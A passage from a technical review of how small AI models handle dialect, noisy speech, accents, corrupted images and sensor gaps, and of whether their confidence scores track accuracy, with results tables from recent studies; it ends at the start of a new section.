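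Unknown words are a different problem, because a model usually cannot work out their meaning from rules. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,851 words from a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a German city. The words include "Schimmes" (hunger) and "Bitzelwasser" (sparkling water).

On average, the models defined 4.24% of the dialect words correctly. The four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 1.84% and 3.08%, although they defined 77% to 85% of English words correctly. Greater size helped a little. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 6.27%, and a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in German scored 4.81%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the best score to 9.24%.

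The test is harsher than ordinary use because the models had to define each word without a sentence around it. Many people could guess what "Bitzelwasser" means if a thirsty person asked for it. The dialect has also been losing its distinctive words, so some dictionary entries may now be rare. But rare vocabulary seems to cause trouble in other dialects too. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) reports poor results for written Tsugaru and Akita dialect and suggests uncommon words as a likely reason.

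Large models can handle some dialect vocabulary. GPT-4o lost little accuracy on Vietnamese dialects, even though they have their own pronouns and question words. Unlike most Mainz words, these words probably occur often enough online for a large model to learn.

### Rewriting the input in the standard variety

One possible fix is to convert the input to the standard variety before answering. Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each question in standard English and then solve it. This generally improved accuracy, but the models still did worse on the dialect questions than they had on the standard ones without rephrasing. They also generated more text, which takes longer and uses more battery on a phone.

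A separate model that converts dialect to the standard form may do better. Tran and colleagues cite studies in which converting Vietnamese dialect this way improved translation and sentiment analysis. One used more than 13,000 sentence pairs, and few dialects have that many.

Rewriting can also hide a misunderstanding. If a small model turns "I'm after taking my tablets" into "I want to take my tablets", the next step receives a fluent sentence with no sign of the error. Keeping the original next to the rewritten version would reduce this risk but make the input longer. Neither approach helps with a word the model has never learned.

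### Continued pretraining on altered text

Another fix is to train an existing model further on deliberately altered text. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, did this with Llama 2 7B, using German, Italian and Arabic web pages. They tried four kinds of alteration and, as a control, unaltered pages.

They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states, using only standard-language examples, and tested them on dialect. The tasks included recognising what a user wants and finding names in a sentence. For each language, the table shows the average gain over the original model across three tasks, in points.

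| Extra training text | German dialects | Italian dialects | Arabic dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Random character errors | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Spelling changes based on sound patterns | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Same words split into different tokens | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Random replacement tokens | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Training on text with random character errors gave the best result on six of the nine tasks. But training on unaltered text gave about two-thirds of the same average benefit, so much of the improvement came from additional training in the language. The errors themselves helped most in German and did not help in Arabic.

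The difference probably depends on how the dialects change the tokens. The German dialects in these tests differ from the standard largely in spelling, which splits words into more tokens. In standard German, 49% of words had three or more tokens, compared with 57% in dialect and 56% in text with random errors, so the errors affect the input much as dialect spelling does. Llama 2 already splits standard Arabic into almost single letters, so altered spelling adds few new tokens.

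Training on character errors also made the model's internal states for a dialect sentence more like those for its standard equivalent. The more similar they became, the more accuracy improved, with a correlation of 0.81. The original model misclassified a South Tyrolean request to set an alarm ("stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah") as a restaurant booking, but the model trained with character errors classified it correctly.

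Accuracy on the standard languages rose by an average of 0.8 points across the five kinds of training. A smaller experiment with Qwen2 7B had similar results, except that the original model was best at finding names in German and Arabic. Neither experiment tested written answers, so it is unclear how much a user would notice the difference.

### Training on real and artificial dialect

Real dialect text is scarce, and training on it can weaken a model's general reasoning. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English. Qwen3 8B's score on a general reasoning test fell from 70.0% to 55.9% and Gemma 3 4B's from 48.7% to 41.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by only about a point.

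Further pretraining had mixed effects on dialect tasks. On sarcasm detection in British, Indian and Australian English, Qwen's score rose from 37.5 to 42.8, while Llama's fell from 38.3 to 34.9 and Gemma's from 34.4 to 12.5. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions brought Gemma's score back up only to 25.8. Gemma was the smallest model, but it was also the only one that started from an instruction-tuned version. Further pretraining can undo that tuning, so Gemma's size may not be the reason its score fell most.

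Artificial dialect can still be useful for training if the test uses real text. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on their converted conversations, and its accuracy at choosing suitable dialect replies in short conversations of the same kind rose from about 30% to 90%. On a test of identifying the variety of real speech and writing, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 38.9% to 58.3%. This gain is substantial for an 8-billion-parameter model, but much smaller than the gain on the artificial test.

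## What happens when the input comes from a noisy microphone, camera or other sensor?

Before a spoken question reaches a language model, a microphone records it along with fans, echoes and other voices, and a program converts the recording into something the model can process. A typed question doesn't go through these steps, so its misspellings reach the model unchanged.

Developers connect sensors to language models in two main ways. In a chain, a separate recognizer turns the signal into text, and the language model receives only that text. In a direct model, an encoder turns the signal into lists of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens. Speech products use both designs, while most models that answer questions about pictures are direct.

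When the recognizer in a chain makes an error, the language model may have no sign of it. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a smart-home system. The recognizer transcribed "Turn off the screen brightness", spoken over background voices, as "turn off this room privately", and the language model issued a command to switch off a privacy mode. A direct model given the same recording correctly set the brightness to zero. Direct models also make errors, in the encoder or the projector, but their input keeps some of the original sound.

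Researchers express the amount of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At +20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

### When the recognizer is the bottleneck

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, measured how much language models' scores fall as noise increases in spoken questions. They used a synthetic voice to read 1,500 Korean questions, added noise, and transcribed the recordings with Whisper large-v3, a widely used OpenAI speech recognizer with 1.5 billion parameters. Four language models then answered the transcribed questions using passages of clean text. The F1 score measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. The table shows how much of its F1 score on the original written questions each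 model kept.

| Language model | F1, written questions | Kept at +20 dB | Kept at +5 dB | Kept at −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.819 | 99% | 97% | 63% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.663 | 99% | 96% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.849 | 99% | 97% | 68% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 0.870 | 99% | 96% | 67% |

Jung and Choi give the typical figures as 99%, 96% and 67%. Models of different ability lost similar shares of their scores, which suggests that the recognizer was the bottleneck. A larger language model can only guess at words missing from the transcript.

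At −10 dB the recognizer got about half the characters wrong, yet the models kept two-thirds of their scores. The clean passages probably helped, since a few correctly recognized words can be enough to find the relevant sentence, but a spoken command comes with no such passage.

The smallest model kept the least of its performance at −10 dB, 5 points less than the 32B model from the same family. This fits the earlier evidence that small models are slightly more brittle, but only one of the four models has fewer than 10 billion parameters.

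A one-character transcription error can change the meaning of a Korean question, because each written character stands for a whole syllable and often carries a meaning of its own. In one example, the speech recognizer turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first dynasty". Qwen2.5 7B had an F1 of 0.647 on 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, compared with 0.819 on the written questions. Some of that gap may exist because the affected questions were harder to begin with.

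### Telling the language model that the transcript may be wrong

Jung and Choi also tried adding a sentence to the prompt, telling the model that the question came from a speech recognizer and might contain errors, and asking it to infer what the speaker had meant. Averaged over all noise levels, this warning changed the F1 of the two 32B models by less than 0.01. It lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 0.738 to 0.730 and SOLAR's from 0.606 to 0.569.

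A recognizer normally computes probabilities for several possible transcripts, and it could pass these on to the language model. Unlike a general warning, they would show which words are doubtful. In the earlier example of the timer and the extractor fan, the recognizer might send "fifty (55%) or fifteen (45%)" instead of just "fifty". The language model would then have a reason to ask which one the user meant.

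Jung and Choi did not test this, and it could fail because the recognizer's probabilities may become unreliable in noise or because a small language model may not use them. A developer could avoid the second problem for a few critical items, such as times, doses and names, by having ordinary software prompt the user for confirmation whenever the top two candidates have similar probabilities.

### Does direct audio help?

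Choi and colleagues compared chains with direct models whose language models were the same size. The chains used Whisper large-v3 followed by Qwen2.5 3B or 7B, and the direct models were Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 7B. The researchers fine-tuned all four on written examples of the tasks, then tested them on speech mixed with other voices. The table gives their scores at 0 dB.

| Task at 0 dB | Chain, 3B | Chain, 7B | Direct, 3B | Direct, 7B |
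|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smart-home commands | 59.5 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| What the user wants | 26.2 | 26.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Names and other details | 20.4 | 20.7 | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| Exact call to a device function | 44.7 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 55.3 |

Replacing the 3B language model with the 7B one barely changed the chain's scores, which is further evidence that the recognizer limits a chain's performance. The 3B direct model did better than the 7B chain on every task except names and details. On clean recordings of the device commands, all four systems scored between 89% and 91%.

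Direct models were less reliable on exact words. In one recording, the recognizer correctly transcribed a request for rap music, but the direct model chose rock. This kind of error is hard for a user to diagnose because there is no transcript to check.

Giving the model audio directly also worked better in Jung and Choi's Korean test. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's lead over a chain with a similar language model grew from 0.037 on clean speech to 0.112 at −10 dB. But the two studies share authors and tested the same family of direct models.

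Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found the opposite with other models. The study compared a chain of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5 7B with four direct models: Ultravox (8.4 billion parameters), Qwen2-Audio (8.2 billion), Phi-4-Multimodal (5.6 billion) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive and answering common-sense questions. At 0 dB, the chain lost 0.5 to 4.2 points, while the direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the review and common-sense tasks.

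Billa suggests that Whisper handles noise well because it was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio. Giving a language model audio directly, instead of a transcript, may therefore help only if the model's encoder is about as robust as a good speech recognizer. Fine-tuning might also explain some of the disagreement, since Choi and colleagues fine-tuned their models for each task.

A direct model may also form something like a transcript internally. Billa applied the language model's final output step to its intermediate states and found words from the recording there. Removing text information from these states worsened the model's performance. When Ultravox and a chain with the same language model both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. The transcript was correct for most of these shared errors, so better audio processing would not have prevented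 them.

Small direct models can also fail at transcription itself. Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *PARSA-Bench*, tested eight audio models on Persian speech. They used word error rate, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of extra words. For Gemma 3n E4B, a model Google built for phones, the median was 50% but the average was 889%. On 13% of recordings, the model repeated a phrase until it reached the length limit. Gemma 3n E2B did so on 12% of recordings. Of the two larger Qwen models, the one with 7 billion parameters did so on 0.6%, and the one with 30 billion never did. Removing the repetitions lowered E4B's average to 58%. Whisper large-v3 averaged 30% on the same recordings, so a dedicated recognizer was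 the better choice for Persian transcription.

Giving weak models a correct transcript along with the audio raised their scores nearly to the level they reached with text alone. This suggests giving the language model both the audio and a transcript from a speech recognizer. However, the transcripts in this test contained no errors, so a real recognizer would help less.

### Accents

Accent changes how words sound, unlike written dialect, which changes the words and grammar. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognizers with 0.24 to 8 billion parameters on about 43,000 recordings of English. Indian and African accents were the hardest for every recognizer. The table shows word error rates for the three sizes of Whisper.

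| Recognizer | All accents | Indian accents | Inserted words, Indian accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small (0.24B) | 16.6% | 17.6% | 3.2% |
| Whisper medium (0.76B) | 12.6% | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 (1.5B) | 11.0% | 19.0% | 9.6% |

The largest version made the fewest errors overall but the most on Indian accents, mainly because it inserted words nobody had said. Some of these insertions were loops, such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of". Others were fluent sentences with a different meaning, such as "go and see what happens" for "grow sea monkeys". The Indian-accent group has only 511 recordings, so a few long loops can raise its error rate considerably.

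Model family again mattered more than size. Qwen3-ASR, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an overall error rate of 10.1%, against 10.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Granite recognizer. Error rates varied least across the six accent groups for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-ASR, ranging from 4.4% to 8.0%. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that recognizers do worse on accents when their encoders compress the sound heavily before it reaches the language model. The two Granite models compress it most, and their error rates varied more across accents than those of Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, but the companies also used different training data.

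Qwen3-ASR 1.7B performed well in quiet conditions, but noise affected its accuracy differently across accents. Its error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% in quiet conditions to 11.3% at +10 dB, while its error rate for Canadian accents fell from 4.6% to 3.9%.

In a second set of recordings, American speakers read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the results. All nine recognizers made the most errors for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest error rate for them, 8.5%, but this was three times its rate for White speakers (2.8%). Whisper large-v3 had a much smaller gap, with 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for White speakers, but it made more errors than Qwen3-ASR for both groups.

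Other studies also disagree about whether larger models handle accented speech better. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports that larger Whisper models made fewer errors on second-language English under every training method tried. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), larger speech models were only marginally better than recognizers half their size on some kinds of African-accented speech, and worse on conversations. Error rates that were below 10% on standard English tests rose to between 20% and 40% or more on African accents.

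The sound of a voice can affect a direct model's answers as well as which words it recognizes. *VIBE* (2026) found that audio models' open-ended answers changed with the speaker's accent, most of all when people asked for advice. The models' ranking by accent bias was similar on two separate collections of recordings. A chain removes the accent before the question reaches the language model, but the recognizer may still make more errors for some accents.

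### Words that nobody said

Whisper's text generator is a kind of language model. When the audio contains little usable information, it can produce phrases common in its training data, such as "thank you for watching". In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on recordings without any speech. The model wrote words for 62% of the clips of room noise, 97% of the music clips and 90% of the clips of other sounds. If stray punctuation is counted too, it wrote something for every clip.

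Estimates of this problem vary widely. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found invented text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Zolkepli's higher rates may be partly due to switching off Whisper's retries, which normally replace some bad outputs. The problem is far less common with ordinary speech. Zolkepli cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 recordings, in which about 1% of transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of these, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more frequent for people who paused longer, which is common in aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke.

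Zolkepli tested only large versions of Whisper, but Ginjala and colleagues observed a similar effect in Whisper small. When they inserted enough silence to lengthen each recording by a quarter, the model's error rate rose to 4.2 times its original level for African accents but hardly changed for Canadian ones.

One fix is to put a voice detector in front of the recognizer so that only speech gets through, but *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a test in which a popular detector classified only 61% of noise clips correctly. Changing Whisper's settings also helped only to a limited extent in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025).

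Retraining the recognizer works better, but the recognizer can then miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose training included recordings without speech, labelled with an empty transcript. The model produced words for only 17% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered 41% of the short phrases that people might say, compared with 70% for Whisper large-v3. Its word error rate on clear English was 10.6%, compared with 3.5% for large-v3.

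Zolkepli added training recordings in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the recognizer has to learn when they are in the audio and when they are not. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in these recordings, adding them reduced invented words in 31 and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the phrases. It still invented words for 48% of a harder set of real recordings without speech, chosen because they had already caused failures.

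### Two image models under blur

Erol (2026) asked in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* whether small image models fail differently from larger ones as well as more often. The study compared SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters at 16-bit precision, with Qwen2.5-VL, which has about 7 billion at 4-bit precision. Each model answered questions about 2,000 photographs and captioned another 2,000.

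Erol tested only one corruption, a moderate blur applied to 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly, and used clean pictures for all other measurements. GPT-4o classified the errors from the question, the right answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. The table leaves out errors about position and number, as well as errors that fit no category.

| Measure | SmolVLM2 500M | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 4-bit |
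|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions | 47.8% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy on captions | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| Points lost to blur | 3 | 3 |
| Question errors: missed an obvious object | 26% | 28% |
| Question errors: right object, wrong detail | 69% | 52% |
| Question errors: plausible guess about the scene | 4% | 20% |
| Caption errors: missed an obvious object | 47% | 17% |
| Caption errors: right object, wrong detail | 53% | 83% |
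| Calibration error (ECE), questions | 0.228 | 0.443 |
| Calibration error (ECE), captions | 0.431 | 0.087 |

The blur test showed no difference between the models, but each made only three errors, so the test could have detected only a large difference. In an additional test on the same pictures, blur did not lower the score of Qwen2.5-VL 7B at 16 bits, and it lowered the 3B version's score by 4 points. These differences are also too small to show an effect of size or quantization.

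Both models scored over 90% on captions because a caption counted as correct if it shared one meaningful word with the reference. In captions, the small model more often left out an obvious object, while the larger one more often gave a wrong detail. On questions, the larger model was more likely to give an answer that suited a typical scene but not the actual picture.

Neither model's confidence was reliable across tasks. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 99.9% confidence on the questions but got 44% of them wrong, so no confidence threshold could have filtered out its errors. SmolVLM2 was overconfident on questions and underconfident on captions.

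Erol also asked the models to confirm that something visible in a picture was not there. On the caption pictures, SmolVLM2 wrongly agreed every time and Qwen2.5-VL 14% of the time. This error would be dangerous in a robot that relies on the model to check that its path is free of obstacles. However, a model that always answered "yes" would get the same result as SmolVLM2, and Erol did not include a matching question whose correct answer was "yes".

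The models differ in size, numerical precision and image encoder, so the study cannot show which of these caused any difference in their results.

### Which image corruptions hurt most

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested far more corruptions. They altered pictures in 49 ways, most at three strengths, for 133 settings in all. The main results cover nine models from four families, ranging from 4 to 30 billion parameters.

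How bad a picture looked to a person poorly predicted how much accuracy the models lost. On MMBench, a test of visual understanding, strongly darkening the pictures lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels to imitate frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. Turning the pictures upside down lowered it by 10.3 points, and the worst resizing and warping lowered it by up to 34.

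Saxena and colleagues suggest that the image encoder is responsible. It divides a picture into small square patches and processes each as a unit. Darkening a picture leaves edges and shapes in place, while warping or shuffling pixels changes the pattern inside each patch. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Which corruptions do the most harm may also depend on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025) compared captions of damaged and reference pictures and found that heavy JPEG compression and motion blur did the most harm. The models in VLM-RobustBench, however, mostly handled compression well. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli give inconsistent sizes for their models, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of size.

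Many questions about a picture are answerable without it, which hides some of the damage. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran each test with no picture and calculated

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy with corruption) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with no picture)

A value of 100% means the corrupted picture was no more useful than no picture. The strongest resizing reached 66% on MMBench.

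This error, averaged over all the corruptions on MMBench, was 3.9%, 5.2% and 3.5% for Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. For InternVL3.5, it fell from 7.7% at 4 billion to 6.0% at 14 billion. The 4B Qwen model was therefore more robust than the 14B InternVL model, and model family mattered more than size. The 30B Qwen model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it is closer to the small models than its total parameter count suggests.

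On MMMU-Pro, a harder test with ten choices per question, corrupting the pictures slightly raised Qwen3-VL 4B's average score. But even clean pictures helped this model only a little, as it scored 31.5% with them and about 24% with no pictures.

### Robots with dirty lenses

Robot-control models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A wrong movement can cause a collision or a spill. It also changes what the camera records next, so errors can build up over a task.

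In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five such models in simulation with up to 19 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur and fog. The table gives average success over four groups of tasks. Severity 5 is the strongest level of corruption.

| Model | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (7B) | 70% | 30% | 19% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (7B) | 96% | 86% | 75% | 59% |
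| π0.5 (3B) | 97% | 87% | 79% | 63% |
| VLA-Adapter (0.5B) | 96% | 77% | 58% | 40% |
| StableVLA (0.5B) | 97% | 89% | 81% | 67% |

Four of the models succeeded on 96% or 97% of clean attempts, so their losses are easy to compare. VLA-Adapter, one of the two smallest, lost the most, and severe blur could reduce its success to zero. But the 7B OpenVLA did far worse than any of them, and StableVLA was the most robust despite its small size.

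StableVLA is VLA-Adapter with a different projector. Fu and colleagues had compared the model's internal signals for clean and noisy images and found that much of the damage appeared in the projector. The encoder describes each patch of an image by a list of numbers, and each place in the list is called a channel. The new projector calculates how strongly each pair of channels varies together across the image. A real object usually affects several channels at once, while random noise affects them independently, so the projector can weaken signals that vary on their own. It adds the filtered signal to the ordinary one:

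output = ordinary projector(X) + tanh(λ) · filter(X)

Here X is the signal from the encoder, and the learned weight λ sets how much of the filtered signal to add. The unfiltered signal keeps the fine detail that a robot needs for grasping. StableVLA's training included no examples of the test corruptions, so its robustness comes from the design.

The researchers also tested three of the models on a real robot, adding digital noise and blur to the camera images and putting oil or a plastic cover on the lens. When the robot picked up and placed objects, success fell by an average of 18 points from 80% with StableVLA, 49 points from 80% with VLA-Adapter, and 30 points from 100% with π0.5. StableVLA had the smallest drop on all four tasks, but the larger π0.5 started higher and still succeeded more often than StableVLA on three of them, averaging about 70% against 63% when picking and placing.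 Each condition had only ten attempts, so one failure changes a result by 10 points.

### Cleaning the image first

Another repair is to clean the robot-control model's input without changing the model. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on pairs of clean and damaged images to reconstruct the clean version. This network adds 10 to 50 milliseconds per image and needs about 1 gigabyte of memory.

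In one set of simulated tasks, black lines across half the image reduced π0.5's success rate from 90% to 2%. Cleaning the image first raised it to 87%. Cleaning helped SmolVLA, a smaller model, much less. In another set of tasks, the same lines reduced its success rate from 58% to 21%, and cleaning raised it to only 32%.

However, cleaning lowered SmolVLA's success on undamaged images from 58% to 47%, and π0.5's success on images with random noise from 87% to 79%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less robust to the slight changes the cleaning network makes. A reliable detector could protect performance on undamaged images by switching the network on only for damaged ones.

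π0.5's recovery is also a best case, because the researchers trained the cleaning network on images from the same simulated tasks, with the same five kinds of damage they later tested. Settings and kinds of damage absent from its training would be a harder test.

### Gaps in numerical data

Wristbands, glucose monitors and vibration sensors on factory machines produce series of numbers. A program can summarise these as text for a language model, but this setup has the same weakness as speech recognition. If a wristband records a heart rate of 70 for 50 minutes, then slips and records 0 for 10, a program that averages all the readings will report 58. That is a normal resting rate for many people, so a language model given only the average has no way to detect the error.

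The program could instead leave out the zeros and report "average 70, no reading for 10 minutes". The model would at least have the information it needs to identify a loose wristband as a possible cause. Results for speech and images don't show how well small models use such notes, so a health or factory product needs its own tests with missing and faulty readings.

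## Does a small model's confidence still track its accuracy when inputs change?

Typing errors, dialect and noise all lower accuracy, and no repair fully recovers the loss. A system can still limit the harm by asking the user or declining to answer, but this depends on the model being less confident in the answers it gets wrong.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A program can get a confidence score from a language model in two main ways. It can read the probability the model assigned to its answer, for example 0.7 for the token "B" in a multiple-choice test, or it can prompt the model to state a figure, such as "90%". The stated figure is generated text, so it may not match the probability the model assigned to the answer.

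A third method, called P(True), combines the two. The program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true". A commercial chat service may return only text, but a developer who runs a small model on a device can usually read the probabilities too.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence on the same questions. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten choices per question.

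| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |

The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, but on four easier tests it was usually about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, or better. Stated confidence was therefore least reliable on the questions the models were most likely to get wrong.

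Small models sometimes fail to state their confidence when asked. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of sentences from film reviews. Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how researchers normalise the token probabilities. A different method changed Karmakar and Chatterjee's ECE values by an average of 0.149, so values from different studies are not directly comparable.

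Token probabilities also seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that the entropy of their token probabilities is a much better guide to which answers are right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence in four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a calibrated measure that did not rely on the models' statements.

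### Stated confidence barely changes with size

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether a small model's stated confidence can be used to decide when to pass a question to a person. The study covered eleven quantized models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all run on a laptop. Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence as a whole number.

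The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, which offers common misconceptions as wrong answers. Shen set aside 200 questions from each test for calibration and used the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge and 617 TruthfulQA questions for evaluation. There were 25,168 answers in total. The right answer always came first in the original version of TruthfulQA, so always choosing the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options, which reduced that score to 24.8%.

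The table shows some of the results. The last two ECE columns give the error after two kinds of recalibration, explained below.

| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, ARC | 33.7% | 0.522 | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
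| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.579 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.581 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 |

Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which varied little between models. They did not hedge more often when they were likely to be wrong.

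If a model's accuracy falls but its confidence doesn't change, its calibration error grows by about the same amount. Qwen2.5 7B was 19 points less accurate on TruthfulQA than on ARC, and its expected calibration error was 17 points higher. A model can therefore look well calibrated on a familiar test just because the test is easy for it.

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. AUROC was close to 0.5, the level expected by chance, for all models below 2 billion parameters, and the highest value in the study was 0.655. High accuracy did not guarantee useful confidence scores. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509.

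Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test on three models with a reworded prompt. Median confidence stayed at 90% to 95% and AUROC at 0.54 to 0.58, so the original wording probably did not cause the earlier results.

### Rescaling does not change the ranking

Developers can correct overconfidence with a rule that converts each confidence score into a new one. They fit the rule to questions whose answers they know. Under most such rules, a higher original score always gives a higher new one.

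Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function *g* cannot help a system choose which questions to answer, because it keeps the confidence scores in the same order. A system that answers when its confidence *c* is at least *t* will answer the same questions, and make the same errors, if it instead answers when *g*(*c*) is at least *g*(*t*). Recalibration therefore adds no new combinations of coverage and selective risk. It also leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

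Recalibration is still useful for choosing a threshold. However, the proof assumes a single rule for all inputs. A system that could recognise dialect or noisy speech could apply a separate rule to those inputs, which could change the order.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest common rule. It divides the log-odds of the confidence by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability:

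new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T), where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. A temperature of 2 halves this to 1.1, or a confidence of 0.75. A temperature of 100 reduces it to 0.022, or a confidence of about 0.505. The log-odds remain positive at any temperature, so the confidence always stays above 0.5.

Temperature scaling therefore fails if a model's confidence is always above one half and its accuracy is below it. ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, because gaps in separate groups can only add up to the overall gap or more. The remaining error must then satisfy

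ECE > 0.5 − accuracy

For Qwen2.5 0.5B on TruthfulQA, this lower limit is 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276, and the error after temperature scaling was 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and test, Shen's search reached the highest temperature allowed, 100. The remaining error was within 3 points of the lower limit in all eight, and within 1 point in five.

Platt scaling avoids the problem by adding a constant, b:

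new confidence = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −3.04 changes a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.30 and 0.95 to about 0.48. A negative b can move every score below one half, which temperature scaling cannot do. On ARC, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma 3 1B from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.262.

After the correction, Gemma's confidence is about 25% on almost every question. This is close to its accuracy of 25.5%, but the confidence still barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516).

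Shen also tried isotonic regression, which fits steps instead of Platt scaling's smooth curve. It calibrated about as well but merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about 5, leaving fewer thresholds to choose from.

### How many answers does it take to certify a threshold?

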